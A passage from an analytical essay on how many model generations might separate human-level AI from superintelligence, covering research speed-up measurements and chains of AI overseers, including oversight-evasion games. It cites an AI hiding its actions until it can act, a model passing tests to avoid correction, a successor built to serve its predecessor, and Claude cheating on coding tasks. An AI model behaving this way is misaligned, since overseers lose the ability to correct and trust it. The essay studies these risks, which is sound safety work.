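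He also names the bottleneck that Byrnes cannot find. An early system might need a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, and getting from there to the brain's efficiency would take a lot of algorithmic work. If each generation is a hundredfold increase in computation, covering that gap would take two generations. He estimates that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computation to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one, which would take one or two.

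Byrnes replies that imitation would hold a brain-like system back, just as a person who automatically repeated whatever they heard would understand less. A hybrid also doesn't count against him while it is no better than existing language models, because his claim only concerns what happens after the new method can do something those models cannot.

Other commenters argued about whether parts of the brain's algorithm would be useful on their own. One pointed out that evolution finds improvements one at a time, and each has to help the animal that carries it. So if the brain has twenty important innovations, an AI with six of them should already be useful. Another compared the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is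 in place. The better comparison depends on how researchers proceed, since copying the brain could produce a sudden jump, while looking for useful additions to existing AI probably would not.

Greenblatt gives a 3% chance that a small team, with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. He puts the chance of a sudden gain worth at least two years of ordinary progress, or perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute, at about 10% before AI fully automates AI research and about 20% before AI is far into superintelligence.

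### What language models have shown since 2023

Language models did not cross the human range in a month. OpenAI needed eleven main releases to get from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. Its newest models can beat specialists on some mathematical problems but still need help with a few hours of ordinary research. Imperfect versions were useful throughout, as Christiano predicted.

In 2025, Greenblatt counted the huge investment in AI as evidence against the single-step view, which gave no reason to expect it. But he thought this investment was only about twice as likely if the gradual view was true. By that estimate, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give the single-step view a one-in-three chance, and someone who had been 90% sure of it should still be about 82% sure.

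Yudkowsky's answer in Yudkowsky and Christiano predates most of these models. He says that training on huge datasets produces a wide but shallow ability, which offers an alternative route into some fields but leaves the deeper generality of humans still to be found. In a later TED talk, he guessed that superintelligence is zero to two breakthroughs away, each about the size of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If the number is zero, superintelligence should arrive over a series of releases, as recent progress has. If it is one or two, recent progress could make the final jump bigger, because each new language model adds to the abilities that the first deeply general AI would start with. Yudkowsky noted in 2021 that such an AI might begin with abilities early humans never had, such as writing code, doing exact arithmetic and accessing its own program.

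Byrnes goes further, saying that language models will never scale to superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. As a test, he suggests an AI that founds a company and builds it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. The models of 2026 are nowhere near passing it, but two of his other expectations now look weaker. He thought it unclear how AI could get much beyond existing human knowledge, but an AI has since solved a Millennium problem. He also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like a programming library, but by November 2026 a pretraining researcher at OpenAI was crediting Codex with key insights. Mathematics and AI training research both suit language models because a computer can check many proofs and a short experiment can check many training ideas. Byrnes could still be right about work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer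 from a bad one.

### What a count of one requires

Five things would all have to be true for a single generation to separate human-level AI from superintelligence. Language models would have to lack something important, and the missing part would have to do little until it was nearly complete. Developers would have to be unable to get much out of attaching an early version to their existing models. The finished system would need a lot of room to grow on existing chips. Finally, the developer would have to scale it up at once instead of stopping to test a version near human level. Byrnes thinks a group with good secrecy and a long lead could stop, but would gain months at best.

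On his figures, room to grow is the easiest condition to meet. If human-level AI took 2 × 10^22 FLOP and a developer had enough compute for 10^28, the next run could be 5.7 orders of magnitude larger. At Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 SDs per order, the resulting model would be about 7 SDs beyond the best human. At 1.8 SDs per order, which is below the range Greenblatt gives for brain size, it would reach the AI Futures Project's threshold of 10 SDs in one run.

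On this view, there would be little warning. Byrnes expects the new method to look like a niche research subject until very shortly before superintelligence, so the lack of impressive early versions can't count against his view, which predicts it. Testing the AI might not help much either, because a system that keeps learning could fail a test and work out the answer later. Yudkowsky adds that an AI able to hide 95% of what it is doing would wait, and only one that could hide everything would act, so developers would learn very little from the weaker AI's good behaviour.

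Some evidence could still appear in advance. A small system that learned a skill from a thousandth of the data or computation that language models need would support Byrnes, especially if its scores rose much faster with each tenfold increase in computation. A long stall in the length of projects that language models can finish alone would also support him. If brain-inspired methods entered ordinary models as a series of modest improvements, the case for a single step would be much weaker.

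Yudkowsky's reactor example suggests another kind of warning. The physicists in Chicago measured the neutrons as they added each layer of the pile and predicted which layer would make it critical, so the jump in output did not surprise them. The corresponding measurement for AI is how much each model speeds up the building of the next.

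## The case for a long sequence: DeepMind's report and the measured feedback loop

Measuring how much each model speeds up the next matters most if AI, like a reactor, has a threshold to cross. Genewein and colleagues put no such threshold at human level. They treat machine intelligence as a continuum that extends far beyond human ability. Universal AI, a mathematical ideal developed by co-author Marcus Hutter, is at the far end. It would do as well as possible, on average, across every task a computer could simulate, but no real computer could run it. The ideal leaves plenty of room for improvement above human level but gives no way to count the models that improvement would take.

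The best support for a long sequence of models is the way developers have improved their algorithms. Genewein and colleagues attribute the threefold yearly gain in efficiency largely to many small changes, and much less to breakthroughs like the transformer. A dozen improvements of 10% each are enough to triple efficiency. If this pattern continues above human level, a developer can divide the progress to superintelligence among as many models as it likes. The record shows that progress can be fast without Byrnes's missing algorithm, but it can't rule that algorithm out, because developers mostly refined the same broad approach during this period.

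Genewein and colleagues also doubt that human-level AI will transform society in a single step. They think society may instead go through a series of transformations as AI leads to breakthroughs in many areas of science and technology. This doesn't settle the number of models, because people could spend years applying one very capable model, and it could cause several of those breakthroughs.

### Four pathways and what could slow them

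DeepMind's report describes four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up AGI, shifts to new paradigms, large collectives of agents, and recursive improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. A developer could follow all four at once, but they have different implications for the number of generations.

Scaling gives the simplest version of a long sequence. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, the cautious rate in DeepMind's report, it will be a thousand times larger by the end of the decade and ten billion times larger in ten years. That ten-year increase is ten orders of magnitude, more than the 8.3 that, at Greenblatt's rate, separate a system matching the best experts from superintelligence as the AI Futures Project defines it. A developer that released one flagship model a year would need nine releases to cover those 8.3 orders of magnitude.

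Several things could slow this down. Spending on hardware has grown 2.5-fold a year, which can't continue indefinitely. If spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still raise effective compute about 4.5-fold a year, and the 8.3 orders of magnitude would take nearly thirteen years instead of just over eight. Developers could also run out of good training data, although Genewein and colleagues think models could learn from data they generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. Scaling laws, the curves that relate computation to performance, also tend to flatten eventually, and some simple ones have broken down.

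These frictions affect the number of generations differently. A shortage of money or chips makes progress take more years, but a developer that trains a model for every tenfold gain still trains nine. If the curves flatten, each order of magnitude adds less ability, so more are needed. At half of Greenblatt's rate, the total would be 16.7 orders of magnitude, or seventeen tenfold generations.

New paradigms could keep progress going if current methods reach their limits, which Genewein and colleagues say may happen by the end of the decade. This pathway fits a long sequence least well, because a single discovery could produce a large jump and nobody can plan when it will happen. The argument for many steps is therefore strongest if the current approach lasts and weakest if it fails and something much better replaces it.

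Recursive improvement could speed up the other three. Genewein and colleagues think AI systems are plausibly already doing a weak form of it by producing better training data for their successors. In theory, a strong enough feedback loop would make growth accelerate without limit, but they consider that a big assumption because friction usually slows growth in natural systems, bending the curve into an S. They say nobody knows when growth would slow in automated AI research, and they recommend tracking how much of the research AI does.

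### When ability rises without a new model

Collectives complicate counting generations because, under DeepMind's definition, extra copies of an existing model can cover part of the distance from human-level AI to superintelligence. Copies are also getting cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed workload falls at least fourfold a year, even if spending on hardware stops growing. At a fourfold annual decline, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

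Suppose a company can run 1,000 copies of an expert-level model, and each does three person-years of work a year because it runs around the clock. Together they do 3,000 person-years of work a year, while DeepMind's definition requires more than 100,000. If the number of copies grows tenfold a year, the company passes that figure in about eighteen months without training a new generation of more capable models.

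Besides supplying enough labour, the AI has to outperform a group whose members can correct one another. Copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, and some problems can't be split into a thousand parts. Genewein and colleagues also note that more advanced AIs may need much more computation per copy, and that developers may use their chips for research instead of running copies. In contests such as cyber-defence, where an opponent may have the newest model, many copies of an old one may not be enough.

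Cheaper models also make generations harder to count. Developers often cut running costs by training a smaller model to match an older, larger one. The smaller model doesn't count as a new generation, but it could still make the collective much stronger. A developer that tests a model only when it is new could miss most of what it can do two years later in a group a hundred times as large.

Some AI research already works this way on a small scale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers log 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, and that a growing number run four or more agents at once. But people still do nearly all the high-level planning, so the agents work more like a large staff than a collective that runs itself.

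### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Naam accepts that AI is already improving AI, but calculates that this feedback loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He sorts self-improvement into five types. The first raises human productivity, the next three are increasingly autonomous but have diminishing returns, and only the fifth is a runaway loop. He thinks the industry has made real progress on the first two, and that there is no clear evidence of the others. He expects AI to eventually improve itself autonomously, but doubts that this will become a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough.

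A simplified model, in the spirit of Yudkowsky's reactor, shows what a loop this weak would do. Suppose that each increase in the pace of research leads to a better model, which increases the pace again by $k$ times as much. The loop sustains itself once $k$ reaches 1. If "stronger" refers to $k$, Naam's estimate puts it between 0.1 and 0.2 today. Now suppose AI tools have doubled the pace of research. The further increases add up to

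$$\text{final pace} = 1 + \left(1 + k + k^2 + \dots\right) = 1 + \frac{1}{1-k}$$

The pace of research settles at 2.1 to 2.25 times its original level and stops accelerating unless something outside the loop speeds it up.

Naam supports his scepticism with the developers' own data. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. If failures are independent, a project of 20 such tasks would finish without help about one time in twenty. *AI 2027* forecast that by July 2026 the best models would be 80% reliable on tasks of about 11 hours. Naam calculates that this is 44 times as long as the OpenAI research tasks that models complete with the same reliability. He also notes that Anthropic's chart of its own research shows no cases of AI completing the work autonomously.

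He acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like, because the forecast concerned coding tasks on a benchmark. A bigger problem with using these figures to judge the feedback loop is that they measure how far AI is from working alone, and AI can speed up research long before it can do that. If an agent succeeds on 86% of short tasks, a researcher has to step in on about one in seven and can hand over the rest. So the data are good evidence that full automation is some way off, but weaker evidence about how much sooner the next model will arrive.

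### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the speed-up directly. Its researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to training and computation data, results from unreleased models and staff interviews. METR published its assessment on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

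The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it is very uncertain about that share. By that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change.

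METR had reason to avoid relying on employees' opinions. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of the company's staff survey, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by October staff using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence.

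In Forethought's model, 900 times the labour gives 30 times the research input, so even if the twelvefold figure is accurate, 12 times the labour would give only about 3.5 times the input. That would explain some of the gap between 12 and 1.9, and exaggeration probably explains some of it too.

The assessment has other weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, raises the possibility that Anthropic was partly catching up, since it used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's index and a company closing a gap can improve faster than the frontier.

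Readers also can't check most of the evidence that METR says it found most useful, because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and did so. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions match his own. By his summary, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but thinks development could speed up further by default.

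Still, this is the best evidence available on the loop. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Because the finding surprised METR's team, it is less likely to reflect their expectations.

A doubled pace doesn't refute Naam, because in the simplified model a loop with a $k$ of 0.2 can also more than double the pace and then level off. A series of models that each add more to the pace than the one before would count against him. The Indian Express reports METR's view that AI's contribution has grown over time, which is some evidence of such a series. Published estimates of the speed-up also rose within about six weeks, from at least 1.5 times in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card to 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card and then 1.9 from METR. But METR says its figure is higher than Haiku's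 because it included newer, unreleased models, so the rise partly reflects better data.

Anthropic's computation also kept growing throughout. METR found that it did not grow faster than before, which does not show that progress would continue on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden's $r$, which has to exceed 1 for software progress to accelerate, applies to a fixed stock. METR's researchers looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computation and data over the next twelve months and saw no major ones, but they have little confidence in that conclusion because their understanding changed several times during the assessment.

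### What OpenAI has reported

OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. In mid-August, its median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day on agents, at list prices. By October, OpenAI put the figure at $2,400, and the heaviest tenth of users used $23,000 or more.

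Spending shows how much researchers use agents, but it is weaker evidence of what they gain from them. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computation and 40% of its staff. Someone willing to lose 40% of the team must think each remaining person gets about 1.7 times as much done with agents as without them. That is far below the twelvefold figure at Anthropic, but the questions differed and both answers are opinions.

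OpenAI has also begun to treat self-improvement as a present risk. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which tracks abilities that could cause severe harm, covers AI self-improvement because faster research could make AI harder for people to control. In July 2026, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) listed none of the three GPT-5.6 models as reaching the High threshold in this category. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, classifies GPT-6.2 Astra as High, the first model at that level that OpenAI has deployed outside the company.

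The tests behind this decision cover parts of research work. In one, the model must find out why a past OpenAI experiment failed. In others, it must write faster code for an OpenAI chip, cut the time needed to train a small language model, or improve an existing model within a fixed budget. Mowshowitz describes the jump on the small-model test as huge. He considers the tests incomplete, but good enough when combined with experience from internal use.

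The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach High, yet it scored close to Astra on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index. Two models can therefore have similar scores on a general index when only one of them crosses a threshold in AI research. If the chain of models begins when AI takes over research, it could begin with an unremarkable gain in general ability. A High rating doesn't mean that AI has taken over research. OpenAI says that people are still central to its research, and that it doesn't intend its reports as a plan to pursue full self-improvement.

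### Patel's reading of the same evidence

Patel starts from much of the same evidence as Naam but reaches nearly the opposite view. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects automated research to fit so much progress into a single year that the expert-level AI he forecasts by 2030 could plausibly arrive in 2027.

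Patel cites METR's assessment, the rise in spending on agents at OpenAI and the Anthropic chart that Naam also uses. Naam notes that the chart shows no autonomous research. Patel notes that the share of work Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August. Both descriptions are accurate, since Naam is describing the current state of AI and Patel its rate of progress.

The speed of progress in mathematics did the most to change Patel's mind. He recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition in 2024. They won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. He expects models to make similar progress in AI research, because much of it consists of connecting ideas that other people have already published. His example is the transformer. Many researchers had identified attention,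 its central mechanism, before the 2017 paper, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier.

That example relies on hindsight, because Douglas knows which ideas from 2015 turned out to matter. A tireless AI working at the time would have had to test many other combinations, and each test of a training method uses chips and time that checking a proof doesn't. Patel's argument is strongest for improvements that show up in small experiments that use little compute. It also supports a long sequence as much as a short one, because many such improvements can be spread across many models as easily as they can be put into one.

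### What the loop changes in the count

Naam and Patel disagree mainly about speed. Speed doesn't change the distance to superintelligence, and it affects the number of generations only if it changes how much progress a developer puts into each model. The table shows this for the 8.3 orders of magnitude between human-level AI and the AI Futures Project's superintelligence, with partial generations rounded up.

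| Pace | Time to cover the distance | One new top model a year | One every two months | One for each tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate | 8.3 years | 9 models, each gaining 10-fold | 50 models, each gaining 1.5-fold | 9 models |
| 1.9 times that pace, as at Anthropic | 4.4 years | 5 models, each gaining 80-fold | 27 models, each gaining twofold | 9 models |
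| Six orders of magnitude a year, Greenblatt's guess for full automation | 1.4 years | 2 models, each gaining a millionfold | 9 models, each gaining 10-fold | 9 models |

The middle row assumes that when Anthropic's index rises faster, effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, grows faster by the same factor. Nobody has shown this, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figure. If a company keeps to one flagship a year while research speeds up, it goes from nine modest steps to two enormous ones, but it can keep its steps small by training more often as its pace rises.

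Anthropic seems to train new models often. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models from METR's assessment, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. If each was better than the last, Anthropic trained three generations in about four months.

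## How the number of steps affects a chain of overseers

A developer that trains new models more often takes smaller steps in capability, but it also has more handovers to get right. Whether this makes bootstrapping safer depends on how much easier it is to check a successor that is only slightly more capable.

If each hand-over succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of three succeeds 97% of the time, a chain of ten 90% and a chain of thirty 74%. A chain of 270, the number of daily versions that OpenBrain could produce in nine months of *AI 2027*, succeeds 7% of the time. But this simple calculation gives every step the same risk, and a better one would make the risk depend on the size of the step. A model changes far less in a day of training than between flagships, so a daily update should go wrong much less than 1% of the time.

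### Oversight as a series of games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, made such a calculation for what they call nested scalable oversight, which is another name for bootstrapping:

1. People start with a model they trust and use it to check a somewhat stronger model that they don't trust yet.
2. If the check succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted one.
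3. The newly trusted model checks a still stronger one, and so on up to the most capable model.

Engels and colleagues treat each check as a game that either the overseer or the model under oversight wins, which lets them use Elo ratings. Every model has two ratings for a given task, one for overseeing and one for evading oversight, because it can be good at one and poor at the other. They plot both against general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

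They expect skill at a task to rise in a straight line with general ability, but only between two limits. A little more ability doesn't help a model that is too weak to follow the task, just as a slightly smarter toddler still can't play chess. Skill also stops rising once a model performs as well as the task allows. If the first overseer has already reached that point, a smarter one would do no better, so there is no reason to add steps.

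The most important quantity is the overseer's advantage, which is how many points better a model is at overseeing than an equally capable model is at evading oversight. With a 400-point advantage, an overseer beats an equally capable model ten times out of eleven.

### Why there is a best number of steps

Suppose both skills rise by one point for each point of general ability, so the overseer's advantage $A$ stays the same along the whole chain. The chain covers a distance of $G$ points in $n$ equal steps. Each overseer then faces a model $G/n$ points more capable than itself, with an advantage of $A$ to set against that gap. The Elo formula gives the success rate of one step, and the chain succeeds only if every step does:

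$$P(n) = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(G/n - A)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

As steps are added, the chain's success rate rises, peaks and then falls. Each added step narrows every gap, which raises the fraction in brackets, but it also multiplies in one more fraction below 1, which lowers the product. The gain from narrower gaps eventually runs out, because an overseer sometimes fails even against a model no more capable than itself. With a 400-point advantage, no step can succeed more than 91% of the time. Once each step's success rate is close to this ceiling, adding another step lowers the chain's success rate by about 9% of its current value, and the narrower gaps offset almost none of that loss.

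If the total distance is 400 points and each overseer has an advantage of 400, a single step leaves the overseer with no net lead, so it wins half the time. With two steps, each overseer faces a 200-point gap and has a net lead of 200, so each wins 76% of the time and both win 58% of the time. With three steps, each overseer wins 82% of the time, but all three win only 56% of the time, so two steps are best.

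Across a gap of 1,200 points, with the same advantage, a single step succeeds only 1% of the time. The best chain has six steps of 200 points. Each step again succeeds 76% of the time, but all six succeed only 19% of the time.

| Distance | Overseer's advantage | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | none | 9% | 6% | 3% | 0.4% | below 0.01% |
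| 400 points | 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% | 44% | 25% |
| 1,200 points | 400 points | 1% | 6% | 13% | 19% | 14% |
| 1,200 points | 800 points | 9% | 58% | 75% | 83% | 81% |

The overseer's advantage matters much more than the exact number of steps. Over 1,200 points, the best result with a 400-point advantage is 19%, and five, six and seven steps all give about that. Doubling the advantage to 800 points raises the best result to 83%.

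When the overseer is strong enough that steps rarely fail, there is a simple rule for the best number. The chance that the chain fails is then roughly the number of steps multiplied by the chance that one fails, or $n \times 10^{(G/n - A)/400}$. This is smallest when

$$n = \frac{G \ln 10}{400} \approx \frac{G}{174}$$

That is one step for every 174 points of general ability, or about seven steps over 1,200 points.

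Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best when the overseer has no advantage. As the steps get smaller, each contest approaches an even one, so each additional step comes close to halving the chance of success. Even a single step succeeds only 9% of the time over a 400-point gap. By their formula, two steps beat one over that gap only if its advantage is more than about 174 points, which means the overseer catches an equally capable model at least 73% of the time.

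A developer can choose how often to retrain, so it could in principle aim for the best number of steps. But it would first need to know how large its overseers' advantage is, and that depends on what they have to check.

### Measured success in four tasks

Engels and colleagues estimated these advantages by having 14 language models play four games against one another. In each game, one side oversaw and the other tried to get past the overseer. They then used the fitted skills to calculate how often the best possible chain would succeed over a distance of 400 points.

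| Task | What the overseer has to do | Success over 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other players to find one hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a planted fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI contained | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is the best but is barely above chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* reports that Debate's success rate levels off near 50%, although an online summary with the same title says that success quickly falls to zero once the distance passes about 1,000 points.

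Even the 400-point figures go beyond the data, because the tested models' ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a span of only 274 points. These models are also far weaker than the ones companies were building by late 2026. The estimates assume that the straight lines continue outside that range.

The slopes of the lines also differed across tasks. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, skill at overseeing rose faster with general ability than skill at evading oversight did. Later overseers in the chain therefore have a bigger advantage than earlier ones, and the best number of steps grows with the distance. In Backdoor Code, evasion improved faster. Two steps are best there at middle distances, and a single step is best at longer ones because the overseers have lost their advantage. A developer that measured a comfortable advantage among its current models could find it gone several generations later.

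Engels and colleagues want failure rates for oversight like those regulators set for other dangerous technologies. American nuclear reactors, for example, must have less than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Their formula requires an advantage of about 1,900 points to bring a 400-point chain down to a one in 10,000 chance of failure. An overseer with that advantage would lose to an equally capable model about once in 60,000 games.

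They also consider running such chains repeatedly. If each chain has a 10% chance of ending in a permanent loss of control, the chance that none has failed drops below half after seven chains. Several companies racing to superintelligence, each with its own chain, would increase the risk in the same way, so the total risk depends on the number of chains as well as the number of links in each one.

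The experiments tested only single checks, not a sequence in which each model that passed a check performed the next one. The models tried to defeat the overseer because they were instructed to, and a model that had acquired this aim in training might behave differently. The games are also much simpler than deciding whether a new model is safe. The calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, but Engels and colleagues accept that real steps may depend on one another in ways that make errors grow or shrink. It also assumes that one failure ruins the whole chain. This fits the race ending of *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4, but a chain might recover from an overseer's mistake.

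### Shared causes and repair

Long chains are safer than the product rule suggests when their steps share a cause of failure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer's training method has a weakness that defeats every overseer, and that nothing else can go wrong. Each hand-over then has a 10% chance of failing, and so does the whole chain, whether it has one step or ten. Treating the ten steps as independent would give a success rate of 35% instead of 90%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether different safety techniques fail independently or share their failures. Shared failures are bad for a developer that relies on several techniques to protect one model, but they also keep a chain's risk from growing much with its length.

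Repair makes an even bigger difference. Suppose that a sound overseer lets a fault into its successor 5% of the time. If no later model ever fixes a fault, there is a 60% chance that the tenth model is sound and only a 21% chance that the thirtieth is. Now suppose that a faulty model has an even chance of producing a sound successor. If $f$ is the chance that a sound model introduces a fault and $r$ is the chance that a faulty one removes it, the share of sound models settles at

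$$\frac{r}{r + f} = \frac{0.5}{0.55} \approx 91\%$$

It stays there however long the chain gets. With repair, the quality of each step matters and the number of steps hardly does.

Paul Christiano's argument from corrigibility is the best-known reason to expect repair. An AI is corrigible if it helps people find and fix its faults, including faults in its own goals. In a passage quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, he grants that an ordinary agent with a distorted version of its overseer's wishes will probably pass the distortion on, and that later agents in the chain may drift further. A corrigible agent would instead want its successor to share the overseer's real wishes, because it knows that the overseer would prefer a better approximation to a worse one. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes him comparing a chain without this property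 to someone crossing a balance beam, who could fall at any moment, and a chain with it to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine.

### The case for many small steps

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* applies this idea to a whole chain. The post replies to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, partly because developers can't test how an AI will behave once it has powers it never had in training. The post argues that each generation only has to align a slightly more capable successor, so the task doesn't obviously get much harder along the chain.

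In its main example, developers start with agents that reliably follow instructions on AI research tasks that would take a person a year. They ask these agents to build a system they can trust with two-year tasks, then ask that system to build one they can trust in other fields too, and so on. The post's slogan is "partial alignment begets stronger alignment".

The post suggests two ways a model that can only do one-year tasks might judge work on two-year tasks. Many copies of the weaker agent could work together to grade one copy of the stronger agent. Or the weaker agent could train its successor on hard forecasting questions from the past, whose answers the overseer knows and the successor doesn't. Either method gives the overseer an advantage that doesn't depend on being smarter than the successor. The work that goes into oversight would also grow as the models improved.

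A commenter on the post objects that Claude still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour. People can often catch that kind of cheating automatically, but they may not be able to tell whether alignment research makes the next model more trustworthy or helps it escape oversight. The post's reply is that people don't need to judge such work themselves, as long as they can trust the slightly weaker AI that does. That moves the whole problem back to the start of the chain, where people have to align a system not much more capable than they are.

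This is a good reply if overseers keep their advantage as the models improve. Researchers can measure whether they do, and one of the four tasks that Engels and colleagues tested, Backdoor Code, suggests that they may not. The starting point is also some way off, since OpenAI's agents still need help with most four-to-eight-hour research tasks. According to the post itself, agents may already be misaligned by the time they can do a year's research.

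### Faults that nobody can see

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues against the idea that each generation will repair the faults it inherits. Somebody has to notice a fault before it can be repaired, and the post predicts that developers will stop finding faults long before they have fixed them all. It compares them to a shipbuilder who can test a new kind of ship only on a lake. The builder can fix every leak that appears there and still not know whether the ship will survive a storm at sea after ten years of wear. To know that, the builder would need a theory of how storms and salt water differ from the lake, and AI developers have no such theory for a model that has changed itself over ten large research projects.

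The usual way to fix a fault in a model makes this worse. Developers train the model on examples of the behaviour they want to remove, and the behaviour goes away, but they can't easily tell whether they have removed its cause or only taught the model to pass the test. An AI that sincerely wanted to help would face the same difficulty, because it would also be guessing how its successor would behave in new conditions.

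If the post is right, the two calculations apply to different faults. Faults that show up in testing stay rare however long the chain is, because each generation fixes most of them, while hidden faults follow the product rule and build up. Smaller steps would help more with visible faults than with hidden ones. A developer could still test the models at every small step, but the post argues that an AI more capable than human researchers could probably recognise a test and pass it if it did not want to be corrected.

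The post concludes that building advanced AI this way is almost certain to fail. That seems too strong, because its evidence comes from imagining flaws that would pass every available test. The post acknowledges that looking for such flaws could lead someone to overestimate the risk, and that each fault a developer catches slightly improves the odds.

### Evidence from models that train their successors

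Experiments with repeated training give some support to both sides. *Step-On-Feet Tuning* (2024) let a language model generate its own alignment training over several rounds. The model improved for the first three to five rounds, but its performance was dropping by rounds five to seven. Sorting the training material from easy to hard reduced the build-up of errors. The experiment is old and small, but its results fit the theory's pattern, in which extra steps help up to a point and then hurt.

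More recently, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that safety can worsen over successive rounds in which each model teaches the next, even when the first model is safe. Each round was a small update to a fairly small model, and no overseer checked the result before the next round. The experiment shows that errors can accumulate without supervision, but not how many a competent overseer would have caught.

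An overseer that learns from the chain it oversees may not stay competent. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that if developers revise an evaluator using outputs it approved earlier, each round can reinforce its blind spots. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a theoretical preprint, argues that safety certificates for every stage never add up to a guarantee that the system will stay safe. That argument concerns general guarantees, and a developer could still have good reason to think that a particular chain will probably stay safe.

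Developers can guard against gradual drift by comparing each model with the first in the chain as well as with its immediate predecessor. *SAHOO* (2026) measures drift from the initial model for this reason. Suppose a developer accepts any new model that scores within three points of its predecessor on a safety test. Ten models in a row could each lose two points and pass, and the last would be 20 points worse than the original. Comparing each model with the original under the same three-point limit would catch the problem at the second new model. This works only for behaviour that the original model could show, though, and a superintelligence would have many abilities that the first model in its chain lacked.
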